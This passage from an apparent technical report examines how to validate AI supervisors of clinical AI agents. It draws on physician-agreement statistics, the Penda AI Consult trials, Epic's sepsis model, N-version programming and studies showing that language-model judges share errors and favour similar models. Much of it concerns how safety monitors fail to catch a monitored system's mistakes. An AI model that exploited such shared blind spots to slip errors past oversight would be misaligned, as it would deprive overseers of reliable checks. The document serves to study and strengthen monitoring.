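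An AI judge can also agree closely with physicians when both use a weak scoring rule. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 the puzzle cases a few words at a time. After about the first 40 words, it listed the correct diagnosis among ten candidates in 42 per cent of cases, but put it first in only 12 per cent. A rule that gives credit for including the correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten rewards good guessing, even if the judge applies it exactly as physicians do.

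### What agreement can prove

The percentages in the table depend on what counts as agreement. For the puzzle cases and the emergency patients, Buckley and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 5 and counted any score within one point of the physicians' as agreement. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would agree with every physician who gave a 3, 4 or 5. The physicians' average on the puzzle cases was 88 per cent of the maximum, so this judge would have a high agreement rate there without assessing the answers.

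Researchers guard against this with a statistic called kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that always gives the same score. When Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron without balancing high and low scores, the model drifted towards giving the most common scores. Its percentage agreement on the consultation notes barely changed, but a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

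Kappa can also be used to measure how far physicians disagree with one another. In the Nairobi study by Korom and colleagues, pairs of physicians independently rated 1,387 patient visits. Their kappa for whether a visit contained a diagnostic error was 0.23. The physicians found such errors in roughly 32 per cent of visits. Two raters who flagged that share at random would agree 56 per cent of the time, and a kappa of 0.23 corresponds to agreement only about 67 per cent of the time. When one physician found an error, the other also found one slightly less than half the time.

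If the first physician's rating is the reference judgement and the second physician is the checker, the same arithmetic gives the second physician a sensitivity of about 48 per cent and a specificity of about 75 per cent. The second physician had training and worked examples for the task, yet both figures are far below the 95 per cent that ARPA-H wants from its supervisor. An AI that scored 95 per cent against a single rater like this would have to predict that rater's quirks as well as the clinicians' errors.

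A judge can agree with physicians more than they agree with each other, although Buckley and colleagues describe physicians' agreement as an upper limit on what a judge can achieve. In Nairobi, physicians had a kappa of 0.26 with each other on errors in taking a patient's history, while GPT-4.1 had a kappa of 0.28 with physicians and o3, another OpenAI model, had 0.31. This doesn't make the models better judges than physicians, because the inconsistencies of both physicians lower their agreement, and a more consistent model adds fewer. If those inconsistencies are random, a judge that captured exactly what physicians think as a group could reach a kappa of at most about 0.51 with any one of them, which is the square root of the physicians' kappa with each other.

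### An AI checker in Nairobi clinics

Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, told Michigan Public (2026) that an AI tool that double-checks her work had helped her catch an abnormal heart sound in an infant. She said the child would have gone home on any other day. A specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect.

The tool, AI Consult, belongs to Penda Health and runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda is a network of clinics where clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns, provide most of the care. AI Consult reviews each part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, when the clinician finishes it, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Yellow is advice the clinician can ignore. Red is a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, with or without changes. The tool checks a human, who makes the final decision.

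Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that any clinicians had a tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 meaning a clinically meaningful error. The blinding is an important protection because OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

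The error rates below follow from the reductions and the "numbers needed to treat" that the team published for the main study period.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

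These benefits depended on persuading clinicians to respond to the alerts. In the first month, clinicians with the tool ended almost as many visits with an unresolved red alert as clinicians without it. Penda recorded alerts for the second group but did not display them. Treatment errors fell by only 4 per cent, which could easily have been due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians, named a champion in each clinic and told clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the other group.

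The physicians' ratings also allow a rough estimate of the alerts' sensitivity and specificity in detecting errors. Korom and colleagues report how often the physicians found errors in visits where the last signal was red, yellow or green, and the widths of the confidence intervals imply roughly how many visits ended in each colour.

| | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with an error, last signal red | 46% | 68% |
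| Visits with an error, last signal yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Visits with an error, last signal green | 21% | 34% |
| Estimated sensitivity and specificity, counting only red as a flag | 16% and 92% | 25% and 87% |
| Estimated sensitivity and specificity, counting red and yellow | 72% and 48% | 89% and 25% |

These estimates probably understate the tool's performance. When the tool caught an error and the clinician fixed it, the error was gone from the record before the physicians saw it, and some of the apparent misses will be due to inconsistency in the physicians' judgments. The colours were still informative about diagnosis and treatment, but not about investigations, where physicians found errors about equally often under all three colours.

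The Nairobi figures would also be a poor guide to how well a checker would supervise an AI agent. More than half of the Nairobi visits without the tool had a treatment error, whereas ARPA-H wants its heart agents to make serious errors in fewer than 3 per cent of outputs. If the red alerts for treatment kept the same sensitivity and specificity but only 3 per cent of outputs had errors, the share of flags that are real errors would fall from 68 per cent to under 6 per cent. An AI agent's mistakes will also differ from a clinical officer's. GPT-4o may be good at noticing a missing blood pressure reading but bad at noticing a mistake that another language model has explained fluently.

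When Korom and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI judges in place of the physicians, the measured reduction in treatment errors rose from 12.7 per cent to 21.5 per cent with GPT-4.1 and 19.1 per cent with o3. Random inconsistency in the physicians' ratings would shrink the measured effect, so the AI judges' figures may be more accurate. But the tool uses GPT-4o, which comes from OpenAI, as do both judges, and clinicians who took its advice may have written the kind of notes that GPT-4.1 and o3 rate highly. The comparison does not separate these explanations.

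The reduction in errors did not measurably benefit patients. Eight days after their visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had answers from fewer than 40 per cent of patients.

A randomised trial of nearly the same tool followed later in 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, with funding from the Gates Foundation. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians from a panel of six reviewed each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

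Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Kawangware, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. The team designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

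The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. This is reassuring about the alerts AI Consult raised, but a review of red alerts does not cover the errors it missed. The question was also easier than the one the 2025 raters answered, because advice to recheck a temperature, for example, can be appropriate in a visit that contains no serious error.

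### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model assesses patients rather than another system's decisions, but its history shows how far a supplier's performance figures can differ from a hospital's own.

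*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67 per cent) while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all stays, so about one alert in eight was right. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it identified had not already received timely antibiotics, which amounts to one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

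Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported at the time that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. Both sides may have calculated correctly but measured different things. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it was partly detecting doctors' existing suspicion of sepsis.

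Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, all of which had tuned it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results were consistent with the supplier's. One likely reason is that Epic and the outside team now used the same definition of sepsis, the research definition on which Epic trained the new version (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

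Most alerts are still false alarms. When the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60 per cent figure also overstates the model's sensitivity. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses lowers Michigan's sensitivity to 42 per cent.

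### What a reliability test has to contain

Epic's history is the clearest argument for testing on outside data, meaning patients and definitions that the supplier did not choose. Testing at one outside hospital isn't enough, because the score threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. An alert set at one hospital's threshold would have behaved very differently at the other. Testers also have to count the cases a system cannot handle. Buckley and colleagues did this strictly, recording a missing score as the one furthest from the physicians'.

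Expert reviewers should judge each case before they learn what the supervisory AI decided, because a fluent explanation of a supposed error can persuade a reviewer that the error is real. They need to see outputs the AI passed as well as those it flagged. At least two reviewers should rate a share of the cases independently, so that readers can see how much the reference judgement varies between reviewers. Someone other than the supplier should choose the reviewers.

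Each test case should go through the supervisor several times, because a hospital needs to know whether the supervisor's misses are random or consistent. A single run per case cannot show this, however many cases there are. Suppose a supervisor misses 20 per cent of errors on each run. If the misses are random, running it twice and acting on a flag from either run would cut them to 4 per cent, but would also produce more false alarms. If it misses the same errors every time, the second run would catch no additional errors.

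Results by patient group require a lot of data. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity, using data that included 7,401 cases of sepsis. Performance mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures from that pattern. To estimate a sensitivity of around 90 per cent to within five percentage points, testers need about 140 errors in each group. If the monitored system makes serious errors in 3 per cent of outputs, experts would have to review about 4,600 outputs per group to find that many, which is a strong reason to plant errors instead.

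All these results no longer apply once the model changes. Agweyu and colleagues tie their findings to the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and call them a benchmark for that moment. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap in another model at any time, but the trial would then no longer describe the product in use. Even an improved model needs retesting. At Michigan, moving to Epic's second version but keeping the 2021 study's alert threshold of 6 would have flagged more patients than necessary, since a threshold of 14 already caught 60 per cent of cases. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first model.

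The checker also needs retesting when the monitored system changes, but testers don't have to repeat everything. They can run the same secret set of cases after every update to either system and return to full expert review if the results change by more than an agreed amount.

### When the experts are wrong

All this expert review assumes that experts are a fair standard. A supervising AI loses marks whenever it is right and the experts are wrong, so developers could improve its score by training it to repeat the experts' mistakes. A similar problem affects the sepsis research, where Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. A correct alert about a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would therefore count as a false alarm.

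Judging the supervisor by patient outcomes, such as deaths and emergency admissions, avoids relying on reviewers' opinions but requires very large trials. If every treatment failure in the Penda trial came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 12.7 per cent of them, the reduction that Korom and colleagues found, the failure rate would fall from 2.0 to about 1.75 per cent. Detecting that fall would take around 130,000 patients under the trial's own assumptions about statistical power and clustering. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. The supplier would probably have replaced the model before a study of that size finished.

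Outcomes also depend on other things that happen to a patient, including whether she can afford the drug. They are a good standard when they arrive quickly and bear directly on the decision, as a potassium level does the morning after a dose change. For other decisions, testers can use larger panels of physicians. If one physician's reliability is 0.23, as in Nairobi, a panel needs about 14 physicians per visit to reach 0.8, according to a standard formula in measurement theory. That may be affordable for a few hundred test cases. A larger panel averages out random disagreement, but it doesn't correct mistakes that the whole profession shares.

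Planting errors avoids part of the problem, but it works better for clear mistakes, such as a tenfold dose, than for contested ones. When a panel splits evenly on a real case, testers should report the case separately rather than count it as an error or a correct output. A supervisor that holds the disputed order for the patient's own doctor to review has arguably acted correctly, whichever half of the panel is right.

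## Why separately built systems fail together

A hospital could buy its heart agent and the AI that supervises it from different companies if it worries that they will make the same mistakes. Systems built by separate teams from different models seem unlikely to fail on the same patient. Engineers devised N-version programming in the 1970s with the same hope for ordinary software. In this method, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions at once, and a voter selects the majority's output.

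The method depends on separately written versions failing independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input doesn't change the chance that another will fail on it. Two versions that each fail once in a thousand inputs would then fail together about once in a million. By the mid-1980s Airbus was using a pair of separately written programs to control the A310's slats and flaps. Swedish railways used a pair around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. Some engineers argued that voting would make up for cheaper, less reliable versions.

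### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students in senior and graduate classes at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in its specification.

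Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of use.

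The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the worst was right on 99 per cent of inputs, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 127 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence with 99 per cent confidence.

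Researchers found 45 faults in the separately written programs, and by their preliminary count about half appeared in more than one. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification. Students on opposite sides of the country made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others.

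Voting among three of the programs still reduced the average failure rate, from 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have expected voting to reduce failures more than 600-fold, when the actual reduction was about 17-fold.

### The critics and the reply

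Algirdas Avizienis, whose group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had developed N-version programming, attacked the experiment for years, as did three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the objections at length and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which is a convenient but partisan record of the dispute.

The critics blamed careless work, citing the use of classroom programmers, the lack of imposed development standards, and an acceptance test of only 200 cases. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also pointed out that nobody had shown that better testing removes shared faults in particular. Shimeall and Leveson later studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to detect the faults that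 caused joint failures. One plausible reason is that people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs.

Avizienis also claimed a contrary result. His group at UCLA had written six versions of a flight control program in six languages, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults it removed before acceptance. But this counted only identical faults, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson had found many such cases in their own programs, and *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) analysed them further. Knight and Leveson could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. The group's 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left its programmers little room to differ.

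The two sides also disagreed about voting. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. One critic objected that differing outputs would not lead a voter to select a wrong answer. Who is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. A railway can stop its trains by turning the signals red, but a landing aircraft needs an answer. A supervisory AI can often hold a decision for a person to review when it disagrees with the system it supervises, but if it approves an error, no disagreement prompts that review.

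The best answer to the critics was a replication by a NASA-led team from four universities, which included one of the critics. The team wrote 20 programs using methods close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 inputs. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. However, all these experiments used students and small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had set.

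### Why some cases are hard for everyone

A year before the Virginia and Irvine results appeared in a journal, two NASA researchers had explained how programs with nothing in common could fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a large population of programmers who might write the program. For each input, some share of their programs would fail. Call this share the input's difficulty, and write it as d. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability d × d. Averaging over all inputs gives

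P(both fail) = average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d

The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Few real tasks are like that, so separately written programs usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

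Suppose that two checkers share no code, data or supplier, and that one prescription error in five is hard to spot. Each checker has an even chance of missing a hard error and never misses an easy one, so each misses 10 per cent of errors overall. If their misses were independent, both checkers would miss 1 per cent of errors. Instead, both miss a quarter of the hard errors, which is 5 per cent of all errors, because the same errors are hard for both.

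Majority voting raises the failure rate on inputs that most programs fail on. If 70 per cent of programs fail on an input, a majority vote of three programs chosen at random fails 78 per cent of the time, and a vote of nine fails 90 per cent of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from one population. Littlewood and Miller, whom Ghanem and Al-Bander cite for the next step in the theory, considered programmers who deliberately use different methods. An input then has one difficulty for method A and another for method B, and the formula becomes

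P(both fail) = (average of dA) × (average of dB) + covariance of dA and dB

A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. In the prescription example, suppose a fifth of errors are hard for each method. If the same errors are hard for both, 5 per cent of errors get past both checkers, as before. If the two sets overlap only by chance, 4 per cent of errors are hard for both methods, and 1 per cent get past both checkers. If the sets don't overlap at all, no error gets past both. Two methods can therefore miss fewer errors together than independent checkers would, although the theory does not guarantee that any particular pair will.

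### Putting a number on shared misses

Nobody can observe the difficulty of every case, but testers can measure how strongly two systems' misses go together. If A misses a share pA of errors, B misses a share pB, and the correlation between their misses is r, then

P(both miss) = pA·pB + r·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors, the share that both miss depends on r, the correlation between their misses. Both miss 1 per cent when r is 0, about 5 per cent when r is 0.44, and 10 per cent when r is 1, in which case the second checker catches no errors that the first missed.

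Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the formula to an audited system and its auditor, but it is equally useful for a monitored system and its supervisor. If each would get 10 per cent of cases wrong working alone, and r is 0.44, the supervisor will miss about half of the monitored system's errors, even though it would catch 90 per cent of unrelated errors in a test. Some of the errors that testers plant should therefore be real errors made by the monitored system or by another system built on the same model.

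Another formula gives the number of independent judges to which a panel of n judges is equivalent:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number of judges is a concept from survey sampling, where 20 people from one street give a pollster less information than 20 people from across the country. Nine judges with a correlation (r) of 0.44 provide about as much information as two independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation never raises the effective number above 1 ÷ r, or about 2.3 here.

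The effective number measures how much the panel's average varies, not how often every judge misses the same error. In the prescription example, where r is 0.44, only 0.04 per cent of errors would get past all nine checkers, because each checker has an even chance of catching a hard error. But a correlation of about 0.44 could also arise from one shared fault that makes every checker miss the same errors every time. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that up to 4.6 per cent of errors would then escape a panel of any size. A test report should therefore give both the correlation and the share of errors that every checker missed.

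### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have more in common than the students' programs did, because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. The study used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

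When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Using models from different companies helps very little. In the team's statistical analysis, sharing a company raised agreement by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face, so pairs from different companies still agreed roughly 60 per cent of the time on Helm and 40 per cent on Hugging Face. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though the team knew of no public link between them.

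This measure suits supervision well because a supervisor that would have made the same mistake as the monitored system will approve its output. If the supervisor would have made a different mistake, it will probably still flag the output, though for a bad reason.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement in a regulated field. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

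Models can all fail the same questions, as Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of them did. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this. Such mistakes are a problem for all these studies, because models that give the same correct answer are all marked wrong, which makes their errors look more correlated than they are.

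Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel and colleagues report the same pattern in more than 100 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One likely reason is that better models have stopped making the careless mistakes on which they used to differ, and the questions they still get wrong are those with a tempting wrong answer. Knight and Leveson similarly suggested that testing may catch the faults unique to one program and miss those that several programs share.

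Correlation also affects people who apply to several organisations. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. Part of that gap is legitimate, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But an applicant wrongly rejected by one model is also more likely to be wrongly rejected by the next, so applying to more employers helps less than it would if the models' errors were unrelated.

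### Higher marks for similar models

A judge that shares a model's mistakes will mark some of them as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested the size of this effect. Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to calculate how similar each model's mistakes were to each judge's, after allowing for the agreement expected between unrelated models of equal accuracy.

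AI judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges. With accuracy held constant, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51 per cent.

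Kim and colleagues also found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down where they were right and it was wrong. A hospital that upgrades its heart agent but keeps the old supervisor could therefore see more false alarms.

Judges may also prefer the style of their own model family, regardless of correctness. This self-preference is easy to mismeasure, because a judge that ranks its own family first may be correct. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that one common statistic for self-preference mostly reflected how good the models were. The study instead compared how different judges rated the same family, using 9,312 judgements by four families of open-weight models. By this measure, each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage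 points. Much of this preference correlated with the probability that the judge's own model assigned to the text, which suggests that judges prefer wording they might have produced themselves.

The order of the answers made a bigger difference. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers in a pair, the verdict reversed 55.4 per cent of the time. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference among AI judges of medical answers. Their judges scored each answer against written rules, which leaves less room for taste than choosing the better of two texts. A supervisor with explicit criteria may therefore have little self-preference, but the criteria won't help it catch a factual error it shares with the system it monitors.

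### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges drawn from seven model families and including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges answered 1,000 questions on each of four tasks. In the first two tasks, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two explanations, and in the fourth, the better of two replies to a user. For the first three tasks, Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

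| Task | Mean correlation of errors | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Panel's predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Likelier explanation | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better reply | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

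On the first set of questions, all nine judges were wrong on 51, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges gave unanimous answers to 319 questions, and 9 per cent of those answers were wrong. If a hospital ran several AI supervisors and let a prescription through whenever they all agreed, their agreement would be weaker evidence of safety than it appeared.

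The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify the best judge only by using the right answers. A hospital choosing a supervisor without those answers might pick a worse one. People also disagree about many of the sentence pairs, but on the 179 questions where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Kohli attributes just 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the first set to shared difficulty, but this figure depends on measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. Every language model may still misjudge a sentence that people find easy, which would make it a hard input in Eckhardt and Lee's sense. The study shows that the models err together more than human disagreement can explain, but it does not separate the effect of shared training from that of question features that are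 difficult for any language model.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, provides a second measurement. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt had a mean error correlation of 0.36, making them worth about 2.6 independent votes. The panel was still more accurate than any of its members. A panel worth only a few independent votes can therefore be useful, but whether it beats its best member has to be tested for each task.

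None of these panels supervised regulated decisions. Kohli's judges also answered separately, whereas a supervisor sees the monitored system's proposal and often its reasons, which may lead it to make the same mistake. A figure of 0.4 is a reasonable starting assumption for two language models, but it can't replace a measurement on the actual pair.

### What lowers the correlation, and what it costs

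The easiest changes do almost nothing to make the judges more independent. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options and added randomness to the answers, but the panel stayed at about 2.2 effective votes. Having the judges reason step by step before answering raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Standard methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the right answers were available to the weighting method.

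Using a different vendor reduces correlation modestly and unevenly. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. In Kohli's panel the difference was only about 0.05 on the first task, and the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. A rule that the supervisor must come from a different vendor is easy to check, but it would have allowed the most correlated pair in Kohli's panel.

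Littlewood and Miller's theory suggests using a different method from the monitored system's. A short program that compares each dose with the patient's latest kidney result will not misread a sentence in the way a language model might, but it checks only what its programmers thought to include. As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it can also share a faulty data feed with the monitored system, or a mistake in the specification that both sets of developers followed.

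People are another source of difference, but they are slow and expensive. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the models. This estimate somewhat favors the humans, because their majority defined the right answer.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) says that N independent versions of a program cost around N times as much as one, and notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write. But if a single model writes all the versions, it may put the same misconception into each.

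Diversity also increases false alarms. Suppose two supervisors each wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct outputs, and a flag from either sends the case to a clinician. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.44, clinicians will see about 770 false alarms per 10,000 correct outputs. If the false alarms are independent, clinicians will see 975, because the two supervisors less often flag the same correct output.

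A checker that makes different errors from the system it monitors may also be less accurate. Accurate models tend to make the same errors, so a buyer looking for such a checker may end up with an older model, a smaller one, or a narrow set of rules. The table applies the joint-miss formula to a monitored system that gets 10 per cent of cases wrong.

| Supervisor | Misses on its own | Correlation with monitored system | Both go wrong | Monitored system's errors caught |
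|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but similar | 10% | 0.44 | 5.0% | 50% |
| Weaker and unrelated | 30% | 0 | 3.0% | 70% |
| Weaker and somewhat similar | 30% | 0.2 | 5.7% | 43% |
| Much weaker and unrelated | 60% | 0 | 6.0% | 40% |

A supervisor that on its own misses three times as many errors as another can still catch more of the monitored system's errors, provided its errors are unrelated to that system's. The advantage disappears once the correlation passes about 0.14, well below the average in any of the panels above. Before accepting a weaker supervisor, a buyer would therefore need good evidence of a low correlation and would also need to compare false alarms, since the weaker supervisor may raise more of them.

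Testers can collect this evidence for language models by giving both systems the same cases separately, without showing the supervisor the monitored system's answer, and counting the errors they share. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilised after about 200 questions, but the judges got roughly a third of those wrong. If the monitored system errs in 3 per cent of outputs, testers would need around 2,000 cases to collect a similar number of errors.

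Measurement becomes impossible when failures are extremely rare. Regulators expect critical systems on airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such rates. Safety engineers in other industries estimate the share of failures that have a common cause, known as the beta factor, from a checklist of how the equipment is designed and separated.

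## How process plants and aircraft qualify a safety monitor

Chemical plants pair a control system with a shutdown system, much as ARPA-H pairs its heart agent with a supervisor. The control system might adjust a valve to keep a reactor at 10 bar. The shutdown system measures the pressure and closes the feed when the pressure reaches a limit called the trip point, here 12 bar, whatever the control system is doing.

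Engineers design and test shutdown systems under two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 61511 adapts it to refineries, chemical works and similar plants. Aircraft engineers have a newer standard for how to supervise software that is too complex to test fully. All three standards rely on instruments to detect danger, which is more likely to work for a reactor than for a medical diagnosis.

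### Four levels of safety integrity

Engineers first estimate how often an accident would happen without the shutdown system, and decide how often they could accept one. Suppose a reactor would burst once every ten years without protection, and the owner will accept one burst every 5,000 years. The shutdown system then has to cut the risk 500-fold, so its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when the plant needs it, can be no more than one in 500.

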